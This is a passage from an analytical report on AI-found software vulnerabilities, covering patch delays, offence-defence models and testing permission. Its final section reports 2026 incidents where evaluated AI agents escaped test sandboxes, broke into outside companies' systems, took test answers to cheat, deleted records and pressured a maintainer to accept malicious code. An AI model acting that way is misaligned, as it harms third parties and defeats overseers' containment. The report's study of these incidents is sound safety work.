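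On 26 October, the fixes had been out for five days. With a 30-day half-life, 89% of vulnerable copies would still have been exposed. The true share was probably lower because of the large hosts, but plenty of targets remained, so quick patching can't be the main reason there were no mass attacks. The flaws were hard to exploit reliably, and the people who could do it kept their methods private. Dan Guido, head of Trail of Bits, described the company's unreleased exploit as "production-grade" and said it worked against ordinary server configurations. If one skilled team could build such an exploit within days, others may build one later, when the slowest owners will still not have patched their copies.

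Even owners who updated within the hour on 21 October had to update again four weeks later. Another flaw became public two days after the October fixes, and Fadilpašić (2026), in *Experts reveal another major PHP2Shell bug*, reported that it would get no emergency patch. It was still unpatched on the morning of 19 November, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Readies Critical Security Updates to Patch Another RCE Flaw*. Later that day PHP's developers fixed seven critical flaws, according to Arghire (2026) in *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities*. One was an October flaw that the first fix had not fully closed.

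### When reporting still reduces exposure

If the half-life of unpatched copies is 30 days, an attack five days after the fix can reach 89% of copies. Without a fix, it could reach all of them, so reporting has achieved very little by that day. The benefit grows afterwards because owners can end their exposure by updating, whereas without a fix they could only shield the program or switch it off.

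The rule *d* + *u* > 1 from the first section compares shares of users at one moment and leaves out how long they stay exposed. To include time, count the average number of days that a copy is vulnerable while attackers have a working exploit. Suppose attackers have one *a* days after the fix comes out, and let *e* be the chance that they bother to build and use it. If the evaluator reports the flaw, the average exposure is

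*e* × (*h*/0.693) × 2^(−*a*/*h*)

The middle term is the average time a copy takes to get the update, which is 43 days for a half-life of 30 days. The last term is the share of copies still exposed when the attacks begin. If *a* is five days and *e* is 1, the result is 39 days.

If the evaluator stays silent, let *d* be the chance that an attacker finds the flaw and uses it. Every copy is then exposed for *S* days, until somebody notices the attacks and a fix comes out. After that, owners install the fix at the usual speed while the attacks continue. The average exposure is

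*d* × (*S* + *h*/0.693)

Reporting is better when the first quantity is smaller than the second. The table shows how large *d* has to be for this to be true, assuming attackers exploit every published fix after five days.

| Half-life | Secret attacks last 30 days | 90 days | A year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 15% | 6% | 2% |
| 30 days | 53% | 29% | 9% |
| 90 days | 78% | 57% | 25% |

If someone noticed the secret attacks and fixed the flaw at once, *S* would be zero and the threshold for a 30-day half-life would be 89%, the same as under the simpler rule. That rule is too pessimistic about reporting because it leaves out the time before anyone knows there is something to fix. If everyone who rediscovers the flaw is an attacker, the chance of rediscovery passes 29% in about two months at the assumed rate of two rediscoveries a year. At the rate implied by RAND's average lifetime, it takes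 more than two years.

The threshold depends less on how fast attackers work than on how fast owners install fixes. With a 30-day half-life and 90 days of secret attacks, cutting the time to an exploit from 30 days to five raises the threshold from 16% to 29%. Cutting it from five days to none raises the threshold only to 32%, since most of the exposure comes from owners who would have waited weeks anyway. If the time to an exploit stays at five days, shortening the half-life from 30 days to seven lowers the threshold from 29% to 6%. Money spent on getting fixes installed may therefore do more good than money spent on keeping them secret for a few more days.

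The 29% threshold could be too low or too high. The calculation treats every day of exposure as equally harmful, but an attacker who exploits a flaw in secret may target only a few chosen victims, while a public flaw attracts many attackers. If a day of exposure to public attacks does four times as much harm, the threshold rises to 59%. But attackers ignore most published flaws. If they exploit only one in 20, the threshold drops from 29% to below 2%, although attackers are also less likely to search in secret for a flaw they would ignore once it was published.

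The case for reporting the PHP vulnerability is strong on almost any assumptions. Two parties reported the same root cause on the same day, a third followed within two weeks, and someone was attempting attacks before the release. Not reporting it would have left the hosts unprepared for an attack that was clearly coming.

### Fixes that never arrive

Uptake can't start until owners have something to install. Developers usually write a fix for the main branch, the copy of the code that will become the next version. They then have to backport the fix, which means copying it into each older version they still support. If they forget, an owner running an older version is still vulnerable even after installing every update, and attackers can learn where to look from the fix on the main branch.

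Roi Nisimi of the security company Orca searched public code for such gaps and found thousands of results, including serious flaws in well-known projects. He describes them in an interview with Bressers (2026), *Finding missing security backports with Roi Nisimi*. The maintainers usually knew they were fixing a vulnerability, and many of the changes cited a security notice by number. According to Nisimi, small teams concentrate on new features and neglect the tools that would copy fixes automatically. Some had created a label for changes that needed copying but never used it.

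A total in the thousands may overstate the number of dangerous releases, because an automatic search can flag versions that the maintainers no longer support, or older code that never contained the flaw. Once the fix is out, the evaluator who reported the flaw can easily run the original test on every supported release and tell the maintainer about any that still fail. An evaluator who closes the case when the fix reaches the main branch would miss those releases.

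Flaws in shared components create similar gaps. Nappa and colleagues found 80 vulnerabilities in code shared by two programs. The two programs' patches came out up to 118 days apart, with a median of 11 days, so the first patch exposed users of the other program to attack until their own patch was released.

Some devices never get a fix. Adrian Sanabria, who writes a security newsletter, notes that PHP is inside 12-year-old home routers, network storage boxes and many office appliances with a web-based settings page. The maker may have stopped issuing updates, and the owner may not know that the device contains PHP. The half-life for such a device is infinite, and reporting can't reduce exposure through a patch. In the calculation, publication then makes matters worse unless *d* is at least as large as *e*.

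Publishing a flaw warns owners of old devices, who can then take them off the public internet or replace them. Sanabria considers these devices low risk as long as untrusted networks can't reach them. When a flaw affects both websites and old devices, withholding the fix to protect the devices would leave the websites exposed too. It is better to publish the fix with plain advice for people who can't install it.

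### What it costs to patch in a hurry

Owners who wait to install a patch are often making a reasonable choice. Suppose an update has a 2% chance of causing a $20,000 outage. If the owner waits a week, other people will find most of the problems first, and the chance falls to 0.5%. Waiting saves $300 on average. If a successful attack would cost $500,000, waiting is worthwhile as long as the chance of an attack is below about one in 11,700 per day. The risk from most flaws is probably lower than that, but the risk from a critical flaw in a public web server under mass attack is probably higher. Owners who can't tell which kind of flaw they have will tend to handle both the same way.

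When owners decide how soon to patch, they also leave out the harm to other people. Attackers can use a compromised server to send spam or attack neighbouring machines, and customers bear much of the loss when their records leak. Owners will therefore wait somewhat longer to install patches than would be best for everyone, just as vendors do when writing them.

Finding more flaws means more updates to test. In July 2026 Microsoft fixed 622 flaws in one monthly release, which Hendrix and Faler call a record. Bundling the fixes saves owners from installing 622 separate updates. But if the release breaks something, it is harder to tell which change caused the problem, and removing the update brings all the flaws back.

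In the OpenSSF article's survey, 83% of practitioners were concerned about the maintenance that so many updates require, and only 44% felt prepared for it. AI coding tools add to this work by making programs depend on more outside components. Of the organisations and projects surveyed, 60% said this had happened to them, while 16% said the opposite.

The November 2026 outages at Microsoft and the US aviation regulator also hit Apple, JPMorgan Chase and the National Security Agency. Hendrix and Faler rely on a *Wall Street Journal* report to link them to hurried patching. The link is plausible, but the evidence for it is weak. Large organisations install updates constantly and have outages even in ordinary weeks, so some outages will follow an update by chance. To establish the link, we would need to know which change failed at each organisation and how many outages occur in a normal month.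 Without that evidence, the outages are a poor basis for estimating how much harm hurried patching does.

The possibility still matters for the fifth premise. An evaluator who exaggerates severity pushes owners to install a fix before they have tested it, and some will have an outage as a result. After one or two outages, they may also wait longer to install the next urgent fix.

### Shortening the delay

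Much of the delay is avoidable. Automatic updates install patches without each owner having to notice and act, and in Nappa and colleagues' data, programs that had them were patched faster. A faulty automatic update can break every copy at once, but vendors can limit this risk by sending each update to a small share of machines first and watching for trouble. Holding back the rest for a day adds about one day of exposure per copy, which is small compared with the time saved if automatic updating saves several weeks.

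Automatic updates work less well when owners have altered the software or when the only fix is in a new version that behaves differently. The owner of an old PHP 8.1 site can't safely let an automatic update move it to 8.5. Paying for fixes to older branches would help these owners more than a faster update system would.

Advance notice helps those who have staff ready to act. Redmond (2026), in *Critical PHP Security Release Coming Tomorrow (October 21)*, quotes the team behind Laravel, a popular set of tools for building PHP websites. The team said it was working with the PHP Foundation to add the fixed versions to its hosting services' standard server images as quickly as possible. Its customers benefited without having to follow the news themselves.

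The public notice didn't say which versions of PHP had the flaws. InfoQ's description of release day suggests that many operators hadn't used the warning to find out where they ran PHP. A list of every machine and the software on it would have saved them that work. A notice can prompt operators to make such a list without naming the flaw, though even the product's name gives attackers a hint.

Owners who have missed the news may still respond to a direct message. About three weeks after Heartbleed became public, Durumeric and colleagues wrote to the operators of some of the servers that were still vulnerable and left others as a comparison group. Over the next eight days, 39.5% of the operators they contacted fixed the flaw, compared with 26.8% of the others, a large improvement for little effort. An organisation that funds vulnerability reports could also pay for such messages, and send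 them first to the hosting companies that manage the most unpatched copies.

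## Whether AI vulnerability discovery favours attackers or defenders

Attackers can exploit a flaw in the weeks between a fix's release and its installation, and AI models help them act faster. The same models help developers find flaws before attackers do. The offence-defence balance describes which side gains more. In *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) define it informally as the relative ease of carrying out attacks and defending against them, and then give an exact definition.

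Let *A* be the attacker's investment, *D* the defender's, and *F*(*A*, *D*) the attacker's expected success. One way to measure the balance is to fix a level of success and divide *D* by the smallest *A* that achieves it. If a developer spends $1 million searching for flaws, and an attacker must spend $250,000 to expect to find one that the developer missed, the ratio is 4. A higher ratio means an easier attack. Another way is to fix the ratio of spending, for example at equal sums, and measure the attacker's expected success.

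Either measure can change as spending grows, even if both sides' spending grows in proportion. Under an older definition by Sean Lynn-Jones, the balance is 3:1 if an attacker must spend $3 million to beat $1 million of defence. This implies that the attacker would need $6 million to beat $2 million, but Garfinkel and Dafoe show that the ratio needn't stay the same. A tool that makes everyone's searches ten times as productive works like a tenfold rise in both investments, so it can shift the balance even if it helps both sides equally.

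An offence-defence balance also applies only to particular attackers, defenders and aims. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) lists several outcomes that people use the term to describe, including the likelihood, damage and difficulty of attacks. Stealing records from any small business with outdated software could become easier in the same year that breaking into a current phone becomes harder.

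### Finding a flaw and acting on it

Arguments about AI and hacking often mix up three questions that can have different answers: who finds flaws first, who acts on them first, and who gains once everyone has the tool. PHP's developers had known about the problem behind PHP2Shell for about two years, but attackers were trying to exploit it before the patches came out. In Lee's test of GLM 5.3, Firefox's developers had already found and fixed the flaws, so the model only had to build exploits before users updated.

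Garfinkel and Dafoe deliberately leave out the advantage of acting first. Their model is about what happens as both sides get better at searching.

### When both sides search harder

Suppose a system contains *N* flaws, and each unit of effort finds one flaw on average. The attacker gains a zero-day by finding a flaw that the defender has missed. As long as neither side's effort exceeds *N*, the attacker can expect this many zero-days:

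*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The average number of zero-days an attacker holds is the number of flaws the attacker finds multiplied by the chance that the defender missed any given one. In a system with 100 flaws, the attacker has an average of 9 zero-days if both sides find 10 flaws, 25 if both find 50, and 9 again if both find 90.

Garfinkel and Dafoe call this pattern offensive-then-defensive scaling. Early on, an attacker and a defender searching at random rarely find the same flaws, so the attacker can use nearly all the flaws it finds. Later, the defender has found so many that few remain that only the attacker knows about. Rescorla's doubt about the value of searching for flaws fits the early stage.

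The model makes three simplifying assumptions:

- The flaws one side finds have no connection to the flaws the other side finds.
- Nobody adds new flaws during the period.
- Each unit of effort finds as many flaws as the last until none remain.

Garfinkel and Dafoe report that the pattern holds under reasonable changes to these assumptions, and that the defender benefits when both sides find more of the same flaws. AI may increase this overlap. In CyberGym's open search, GPT-5 found four of the seven new flaws that GPT-4.1 found, so an attacker using GPT-4.1 against a developer using GPT-5 would have had only three flaws the developer had not also found.

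The model also treats a flaw as useless to the attacker once the defender has found it. That is a large simplification, because fixes take time to write and install. Let *f* be the share of the defender's finds that reach users as installed fixes before the attacker can use them. If both sides find *x* flaws, the attacker's expected number becomes

*x* × (1 − *f* × *x*/*N*)

The table shows the result for 100 flaws, rounded to whole numbers.

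| Flaws each side finds | Attacker's usable flaws if all are fixed in time | If half are fixed | If 12% are fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 | 10 |
| 25 | 19 | 22 | 24 |
| 50 | 25 | 38 | 47 |
| 75 | 19 | 47 | 68 |
| 90 | 9 | 50 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 50 | 88 |

As search tools improve for everyone, the attacker's total starts to fall only if *f* is above one half. Otherwise, it keeps rising until both sides have found every flaw.

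The last column uses the share of flaws reported by Anthropic that maintainers had fixed by November 2026. It is probably too pessimistic, because many of those reports were recent and attackers won't find every flaw straight away. But self-hosted software is updated slowly, so its true value of *f* could easily be below one half.

### The defenders' advantages

Developers of closed software can search its source code, while outsiders have only the finished program. This advantage is shrinking as models get better at analysing finished programs, and open-source developers never had it. But all developers know what their software is supposed to do, which helps with the part of a search that takes the most resources.

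*Cheap to Hypothesize, Costly to Verify* (Zhang, Zhang et al., 2026) examined 300 runs in which an AI agent looked for flaws in open-source programs. On average, the agents suspected 32 flaws per run and started checking 24 of them, but they abandoned 63% of these checks. Checking a suspicion took about 11 times as many resources as forming it. Attackers have to check their suspicions too, and they can't ask the developer whether anyone can reach the faulty code.

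Zhang and colleagues also found a way to make attackers waste more of that effort. They added decoy code to 33 programs. The code looks vulnerable but never runs, because no input can meet the condition for reaching it. Only the decoy's author can easily tell that the condition is impossible. For example, no whole number has a square that leaves a remainder of 5 when divided by 21. Someone who knows that 21 is 3 × 7 can see this quickly, because squares leave a remainder of 0 or 1 when divided by 3, and 5 leaves 2. If 21 is replaced with the product of two enormous secret primes, outsiders have no practical way to check.

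With the same budgets, five models found between 39% and 60% fewer real flaws in programs with decoy flaws. An agent told that there might be decoys still found 37% fewer. Decoys only delay attackers, though, since an attacker with a larger budget can keep searching. They would also mislead honest evaluators, who search much as attackers do and might report the decoys to maintainers.

Searching before release gives defenders a more lasting advantage. If a developer catches a flaw before release, nobody has to disclose it or install a fix, and attackers can never use it. Suppose developers add 40 flaws to a program each year and fix 30 after release, so the number in use grows by 10 a year. If a model catches three-quarters of the new flaws before release, only 10 get through, and if developers still fix 30 a year, the number in use falls by 20 a year. Garfinkel and Dafoe likewise expect defence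 to win in the long run if defenders can find most of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

The remaining argument for defenders is that the supply of old flaws is limited. Microsoft's monthly security releases covered about 100 flaws on average before June 2026, then 975 in September and 1,415 in October. In *There's only so much code*, an article from the security research group Cisco Talos, Dontje (2026) attributes most of the new findings to models working through decades of old code. Dontje expects the numbers to level off and then fall as developers repair that code and build AI checks into new work.

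The Linux kernel offers an early sign that this could happen. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Says AI-Assisted Linux Kernel Fixes Are Becoming the Norm* (2026) reports that on 8 November Linus Torvalds, who leads the kernel's development, relayed an update from the maintainer of BPF, the part of the kernel that lets small programs run inside it. The maintainer had told him that developers were fixing BPF bugs faster than new reports arrived. Torvalds thought the situation might be starting to improve, but that most other parts of the kernel had not reached that point.

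Some news coverage took this to mean that the number of patches had peaked. However, *Linus Torvalds anuncia el lanzamiento de Linux 7.4-rc4* (González, 2026) reports that Torvalds described a test version released two weeks later as enormous and full of small corrections. *Linus Torvalds lanza Linux 7.4-rc5 con una avalancha de correcciones* (González, 2026) reports that the next test version also contained a very large number of fixes. These versions include ordinary corrections as well as security fixes, so their size is at best a rough guide to the number of security fixes.

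Even the BPF result shows only that developers are working through the known bugs, not how many unknown ones remain. Reports may also slow down because searchers have moved on to other code, or speed up again when a stronger model comes out. Hendrix and Faler list a much gloomier forecast from the same month, in which Jason Clinton, Anthropic's deputy chief information security officer, warned of a "vulnerability tsunami" within a few months.

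### The attackers' advantages

An attacker may need only one flaw, so defenders have to find nearly all of them. If a system has 1,000 flaws and each side finds 95% of them, the attacker still has about 48 that the defender missed. Even a fall from several hundred zero-days to 48 may not prevent any break-ins.

One flaw is often not enough, however, because a well-run system has several barriers and people watching for intruders. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) examines how the chance of a breach depends on the relative speed of the two sides. Let *k* be the time an intruder needs to get past one barrier, multiplied by the rate at which defenders detect intruders. In a simple version of such a model, the chance of getting past *n* barriers undetected is

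exp(−*k* × *n*)

If *k* is 1 and there are five barriers, about one attack in 148 succeeds. If AI speeds up the attackers so that *k* falls to 0.8, about one in 55 succeeds, but defenders could restore the original odds by adding one or two barriers. Defenders can also slow intruders down, for example by requiring a person to approve risky actions. Attackers often move slowly anyway, to avoid setting off alarms.

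Attackers also skip most of the work that delays a fix. A developer has to make sure a patch works for every user and doesn't break other programs, and a company may need several people's approval to install it. An attacker can release an exploit that fails on half of its targets and still profit from the rest.

Many organisations are also slow to defend themselves. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) points out that predictions of a defensive advantage assume that companies will invest in defence. In Garfinkel and Dafoe's model, if a defender invests nothing, the attacker can exploit every flaw it finds. A clinic that never installs updates is close to that position, even if its software suppliers search hard for flaws.

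Exploitation records support this concern. Rosendahl (2026), in *The Q3 Vulnerability Pulse*, another Cisco Talos article, examined the US government's catalogue of known exploited vulnerabilities and found that flaws with CVE numbers from 2025 or earlier made up 33% of those counted. Attackers don't need AI to find these flaws, although AI may make the exploits easier to build.

### What attackers have done so far

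Attackers have used very few of the flaws AI is known to have found. VulnCheck knew of attacks on two of the 442 vulnerabilities credited to Anthropic, or 0.45%. With so few cases, the underlying rate could be anywhere from about 0.05% to 1.6%, allowing only for chance. According to Dontje, attackers were known to have used three of the 975 flaws in Microsoft's September release, or 0.3%, about six weeks after it came out.

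The wider figures also suggest that attackers have not kept pace with discovery. According to Rosendahl, the number of published vulnerabilities rose by 105% in a year, while the number known to be exploited rose by 37%. But that was still slightly faster than the 30% rise in known exploited vulnerabilities the year before.

All these counts leave out attacks that nobody noticed. If attackers had used 20 of the 442 flaws and defenders detected one case in ten, VulnCheck would have found only two. Some of the flaws had also been public only briefly, and attackers often use a flaw months after its disclosure, so the count will probably rise. The figures also cannot show what would have happened if Anthropic had not disclosed the flaws. Attackers might have ignored most of the 442 anyway, or the reports might have helped owners protect themselves in time.

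Rosendahl gives a rough measure of whether attackers or defenders act first. Among the 2026 flaws in the catalogue, 29% entered it on the day they were published, which suggests that attackers were using them before owners had time to install a fix. The share for 2025 was 27%. If AI had given attackers a large lead in finding flaws, this share should have risen more, unless most of the attacks went unnoticed.

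Attackers exploit published flaws quickly. Townsend (2026), in *High-Severity Flaws Exploited in Three Days as Ransomware Dominates Q3*, reports figures from the security company Rapid7 showing that attackers exploited high-severity flaws within three days on average between July and September 2026. This average covers only the flaws that attackers used, so a typical flaw may not be attacked that soon. Rapid7 found signs of AI in 8% of the incidents it tracked, but the true share may be higher because a model's help in starting an attack may leave no trace.

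#### A criminal zero-day

In May 2026 Google announced that its threat researchers had caught criminals with a zero-day exploit that the researchers believed AI had helped to build. *Read our new report on AI-powered threats and our latest defenses* describes it as the first such case Google had identified. The flaw was in a popular open-source tool for managing computer systems through a web browser, and it let someone who already had a valid password bypass the second login check.

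IANS Research's *Google Detects First AI-Generated Zero-Day Exploit in Active Campaign* (2026) reports that the exploit's code had unusually detailed explanatory comments and a made-up severity score, both typical of AI-written programs. These features are good evidence that a model wrote the exploit but weaker evidence that a model found the flaw, because a person could have found it and asked a model to write the code.

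The criminals planned to use the exploit on a large scale, but Google reported the flaw and the vendor released a fix first. Google thinks its discovery may have prevented the attack. SiliconANGLE's *Google says criminals used AI to build a working zero-day exploit* (2026) adds that the criminals' mistakes probably hindered them too, so attackers also take a risk when they skip testing.

One case shows that criminals can get this far. John Hultquist, chief analyst of Google's threat intelligence group, called it "the tip of the iceberg". That is plausible, because defenders are most likely to catch careless criminals who leave obvious signs of AI in their code. However, Google sells security services, and one case isn't enough to estimate how many others there are.

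### Giving defenders a head start

AI developers can try to give defenders an advantage by letting them use a strong model first, as Anthropic did with Project Glasswing in April 2026. The benefit depends on how much defenders can fix before attackers get a comparable model.

Suppose that in six months a model anyone can download will be able to find 100 flaws in a program. With early access, the developer finds 80 of them now. Assume maintainers fix 39% of these in time, which is the most generous estimate for Anthropic's reports up to May. Assume also that each fix reaches 87% of copies, as it would after 90 days if the number of unpatched copies halved every 30 days. The average copy is then protected against 27 of the 100 flaws. If the developer found all 100, that number would rise only to 34. If maintainers instead fixed 90% of the original 80, it would rise to 63.

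The head start may be short. Forescout, a security company, tested 50 commercial, open-source and underground models, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Commercial AI Models Show Rapid Gains in Vulnerability Research*. A year earlier, 55% of models had failed at basic vulnerability research and 93% had failed to develop an exploit. In 2026, every model completed the research tasks, and half could produce working exploits on their own. One of the two best, Kimi K2.5, has open weights, so anyone can download and run it, and its developer can't withdraw it or stop users from removing its safeguards.

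Forescout also found four zero-days in OpenNDS, a program that runs login pages for public networks, including one in code its researchers had already checked by hand. Rik Ferguson of Forescout acknowledged that widely available models might not match Mythos in scale, speed or quality. OpenNDS has also had far less scrutiny than a major browser, so finding flaws in it is probably easier.

Lee's results with GLM 5.3, which came less than eight months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, reveal a weakness in early access. A model that is too weak to find a flaw may still be able to exploit it once the fix is public. The GPT-4 agent in Fang and colleagues' experiment likewise exploited far more flaws when it had their descriptions. When defenders use a strong model to produce hundreds of patches, those patches therefore also help weaker models exploit the flaws. Lee's results don't show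 that open-weight models had caught up at finding unknown flaws, because a published fix shows where to look.

Early access is most useful for software that updates itself within days, such as a browser or a cloud service, because attackers have little time to use those clues. It is least useful for self-hosted programs whose owners are slow to install updates. It also favours the organisations the AI developer selects, which tend to have more security staff than volunteer projects do.

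*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) argues that when a field nears a performance ceiling, defenders can no longer rely on having the better model, and safety depends on whether the capability itself favours offence or defence. For a small program, that ceiling could be the point at which even a cheap model can find every flaw. A stronger model would then find nothing more for the defender to fix, so only the speed of repair would matter.

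Early access is still useful despite these limits. Defenders who start six months early can at least fix the flaws that are easiest to find, which attackers would otherwise find first. An evaluator who tests an unreleased model has the same head start, but loses it if they leave confirmed flaws unreported until the model's release.

### What the balance means for a single report

Garfinkel and Dafoe's model implies that reports become more valuable as attackers search harder, even if attackers gain more from AI than defenders do. Each extra flaw that the defender finds and fixes takes *A*/*N* zero-days from the attacker on average, because *A*/*N* is the chance that the attacker has found that flaw. Removing one zero-day takes ten reports on average if the attacker has found 10 of 100 flaws, but only two if the attacker has found 50.

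Criminals don't search less for flaws when an evaluator fails to report one, so the overall balance between attackers and defenders is a poor guide to whether to report a flaw. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* similarly argues that working out which side is ahead is less useful than looking for ways to help defenders.

The low exploitation rates don't settle the matter either. They suggest that publishing a typical fix is fairly safe, since attackers ignore nearly all of them. But if attackers are equally unlikely to use a flaw they found in secret, the harm at stake falls without changing the chance of rediscovery at which reporting starts to help. For a 30-day half-life and 90 days of secret attacks, that chance is still 29%.

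Most reports will therefore prevent no attack, but a few will prevent serious ones. That is another reason to report the most dangerous flaws first, such as those that let a stranger take over a widely used server without a password.

The share of flaws fixed in time also affects where extra effort should go. Suppose a defender has found 40 flaws and 12% of them, about five, are fixed in time. Finding 40 more would raise the total fixed in time to about ten, assuming that the extra reports don't slow the maintainers down. Getting half of the original 40 fixed in time would raise it to 20.

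## Testing on systems that other people run

The fifth premise is that the benefits of routine reporting outweigh the burden. So far, the burden has mostly been working time. But if evaluators earn credit for real flaws, some may run agents against other people's live systems to find more of them, and the owners of those systems would bear the damage.

### What permission covers

Authorisation is an owner's permission to access or test a system. Scope is the part of that permission that specifies which systems the tester may touch, by what methods and when. A tester with a signed contract still has no authorisation to test a server that the contract doesn't cover.

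Only someone who controls a system can authorise a test of it. The volunteer who maintains the hypothetical loan program can invite people to attack copies of it on their own machines, but can't permit an attack on a library's server. The library can permit one, but if it rents the server, the hosting company may have its own rules about testing.

A penetration test is a simulated attack that a system's owner hires someone to carry out. The table compares a typical penetration test with a bounty programme and an uninvited test.

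| | Penetration test | Bounty programme | Uninvited test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who agrees | The owner and a named tester | The owner, with anyone who follows the published rules | Nobody |
| Scope | Listed systems, methods and dates | Listed products, usually with a ban on disruption and on other people's data | Whatever the tester chooses |
| Who expects it | A contact who can stop the test | Usually nobody at the time | Nobody |
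| If something breaks | The contract says who is responsible | The owner has often promised not to sue a tester who kept to the rules | The owner may sue or call the police |

Bounty rules suit people better than agents. A person who strays onto the wrong server usually notices within a few actions, but an agent can take thousands before anyone reads its log. Some programmes also restrict automated scanning. An evaluator who wants to run an agent under a bounty programme should therefore ask the owner first, which makes the arrangement more like a penetration test.

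### The law in the United States and Britain

The main US law is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids intentionally accessing a computer without authorisation. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court decided that people who are allowed to use part of a system don't break the act just by using it for a bad purpose. That ruling helps employees and customers more than it helps an outsider who breaks in.

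Outsiders depend more on a policy that the Department of Justice adopted in May 2022. It tells federal prosecutors not to charge people for good-faith security research, which means accessing a computer solely to test, investigate or correct a flaw. The researcher must also try to avoid harm and must use the results mainly to improve security. The policy doesn't bind state prosecutors or stop a system's owner from suing, and the department can change it. It also doesn't fit capability evaluations well, because an evaluator's main purpose is to measure a model rather than to improve security.

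Copyright law can restrict tests even on a device the evaluator owns. Section 1201 of the US copyright statute forbids breaking digital locks. There is a temporary exemption for good-faith security research, which officials reconsider every three years. According to *Policy Pulse* (2026), the next review opens in October 2027, and researchers want it to cover work on whether AI systems are trustworthy.

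Britain's Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to knowingly seek unauthorised access to a program or data. The act as passed has no defence for good-faith research. In December 2025 the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said the government was looking at creating one for researchers who meet certain safeguards. Without such a defence, a researcher who tests a stranger's server has to rely on prosecutors deciding that a case isn't in the public interest.

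Liability under both laws depends on what the person knew or intended. An evaluator who honestly believed that an agent was in a sealed environment would probably not have committed the basic offence in either country. That belief would be much harder to argue if the evaluator had already seen agents leave the test and then ran the same set-up again.

Testing on other people's systems carries risks under data protection law as well as criminal law. The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* points out that if an agent takes personal records, British and European data protection rules would typically require a report to a regulator. The company that lost the records may also have to report the breach, but it can't if it doesn't know about it, so its customers depend on the evaluator to tell the company.

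### The incidents of 2026

Between January and July 2026, AI agents under evaluation by several organisations reached real systems that belonged to outsiders.

The best-known case involved OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was running an internal test called ExploitGym, with safeguards reduced. OpenAI (2026) describes an isolated environment where the only permitted outside connection was a channel for installing software packages. The models still entered Hugging Face's production systems and took test solutions from a database, apparently to cheat. They also used four accounts on four other services.

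Hugging Face's security team detected and stopped the intrusion. On 16 July the company announced that an AI agent was responsible, but it didn't yet know which model was involved. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that Hugging Face's staff reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events. The Record reports that they had to do some of this work with an open-weight model because the safety filters on commercial models blocked their analysis. OpenAI's security team had also noticed unusual activity, and on 21 July OpenAI acknowledged that the models were its own. It said it would notify the owners of the other services directly.

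OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to search its own records. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 runs in which Claude could have obtained internet access. In six of those runs, across three incidents, Claude gained access to outside organisations' systems.

All six runs were capture-the-flag exercises in environments built by Irregular. The prompts described the environment as a simulation with no internet access and set no limits on where to look for the flag. The models did have internet access, because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular. In four runs, the model entered one company's systems and reached a database with several hundred rows of real data. In the fifth, the model published harmful software that ran on 15 outside systems, then entered a security company's systems.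 In the sixth, the model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

The earliest of these runs took place in April, and none of the three organisations had noticed anything. Anthropic identified the incidents on 24 July and wrote to the organisations on 27 July. When it published its account on 30 July, it had still not reached one of the three.

Anthropic corrected this account in September. Its first search, which relied on AI agents, had missed some transcripts, and these contained a fourth incident from January. That brought the total to seven runs. A much wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else of similar severity. The new assessment also showed that the model in the four-run incident had downloaded user data in bulk and deleted records, so the damage was worse than first reported.

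According to OpenAI, Irregular told it on 29 July about a similar incident in which an OpenAI model had broken into a real website. Irregular also notified the affected parties. In its evaluations, Irregular had found and reported real flaws in other people's software, so a company with a good record of reporting flaws can still fail to contain the models it tests.

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) had a different kind of incident because it had deliberately given its agents internet access. They were supposed to attack a simulated network and could download tools, as a human attacker would. The instructions named the networks in scope and several systems out of scope, but didn't say how the agents could use the internet. AISI's *Incident Report* lists 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project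 and pressured its maintainer, who refused the code.

AISI's security monitoring raised an alert on 28 July, three days after the first of these actions, and staff stopped every run within an hour. AISI found no resulting harm but acknowledged that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented it. It notified GitHub, where much of the activity took place, and the people the agents had contacted there. On 3 August, it notified OpenAI, whose model had carried out two of the actions.

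### Why the rates cannot be compared

Anthropic's first count works out to one run in about 23,500, and AISI's to one in 12. AISI's rate is around 1,900 times Anthropic's, but the two organisations counted different things.

| | Anthropic, July account | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Runs reviewed | 141,006 | 122 |
| Runs counted | 6 | 10 |
| What counted | Successful unauthorised access to an organisation's systems | Any action outside the test's limits, even if it failed |
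| Tests covered | Many cyber evaluations | One evaluation with two simulated networks |
| Internet access | Supposed to be off in the affected tests | On by design |

AISI's most serious attempts failed, so its count would be much lower, and might be zero, under Anthropic's definition. Anthropic's total would presumably be higher if it included every failed attempt. Anthropic also reviewed many runs in which the model probably never had a working connection or any reason to look for one.

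Task difficulty also matters. AISI's challenge was hard, and in several runs a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe that no in-scope solution existed. An agent in that position can either give up or break the rules. A review that includes thousands of easy exercises will contain far fewer such situations.

Even within AISI's test, the rates should be read with caution because the runs weren't independent. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took unsanctioned actions in nine of its 43 runs (21%), compared with one of 35 (3%) for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Agents left accounts and other material on the public internet, and later agents found and reused them. One run with unsanctioned actions could therefore make others more likely, so these 10 runs provide less evidence than 10 independent ones would. OpenAI's account of the Hugging Face incident doesn't give the number of runs, so nobody can calculate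 a rate for it.

None of these tests was meant to involve a live target, and they show little about what live testing could contribute to patching. Anthropic's models got into the outside systems through basic weaknesses and found no complex vulnerabilities there. OpenAI's models found previously unknown flaws, such as the one in the package proxy, but that proxy ran on OpenAI's premises, where staff could have tested it deliberately without involving anyone else.

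### How credit for real flaws could loosen the limits

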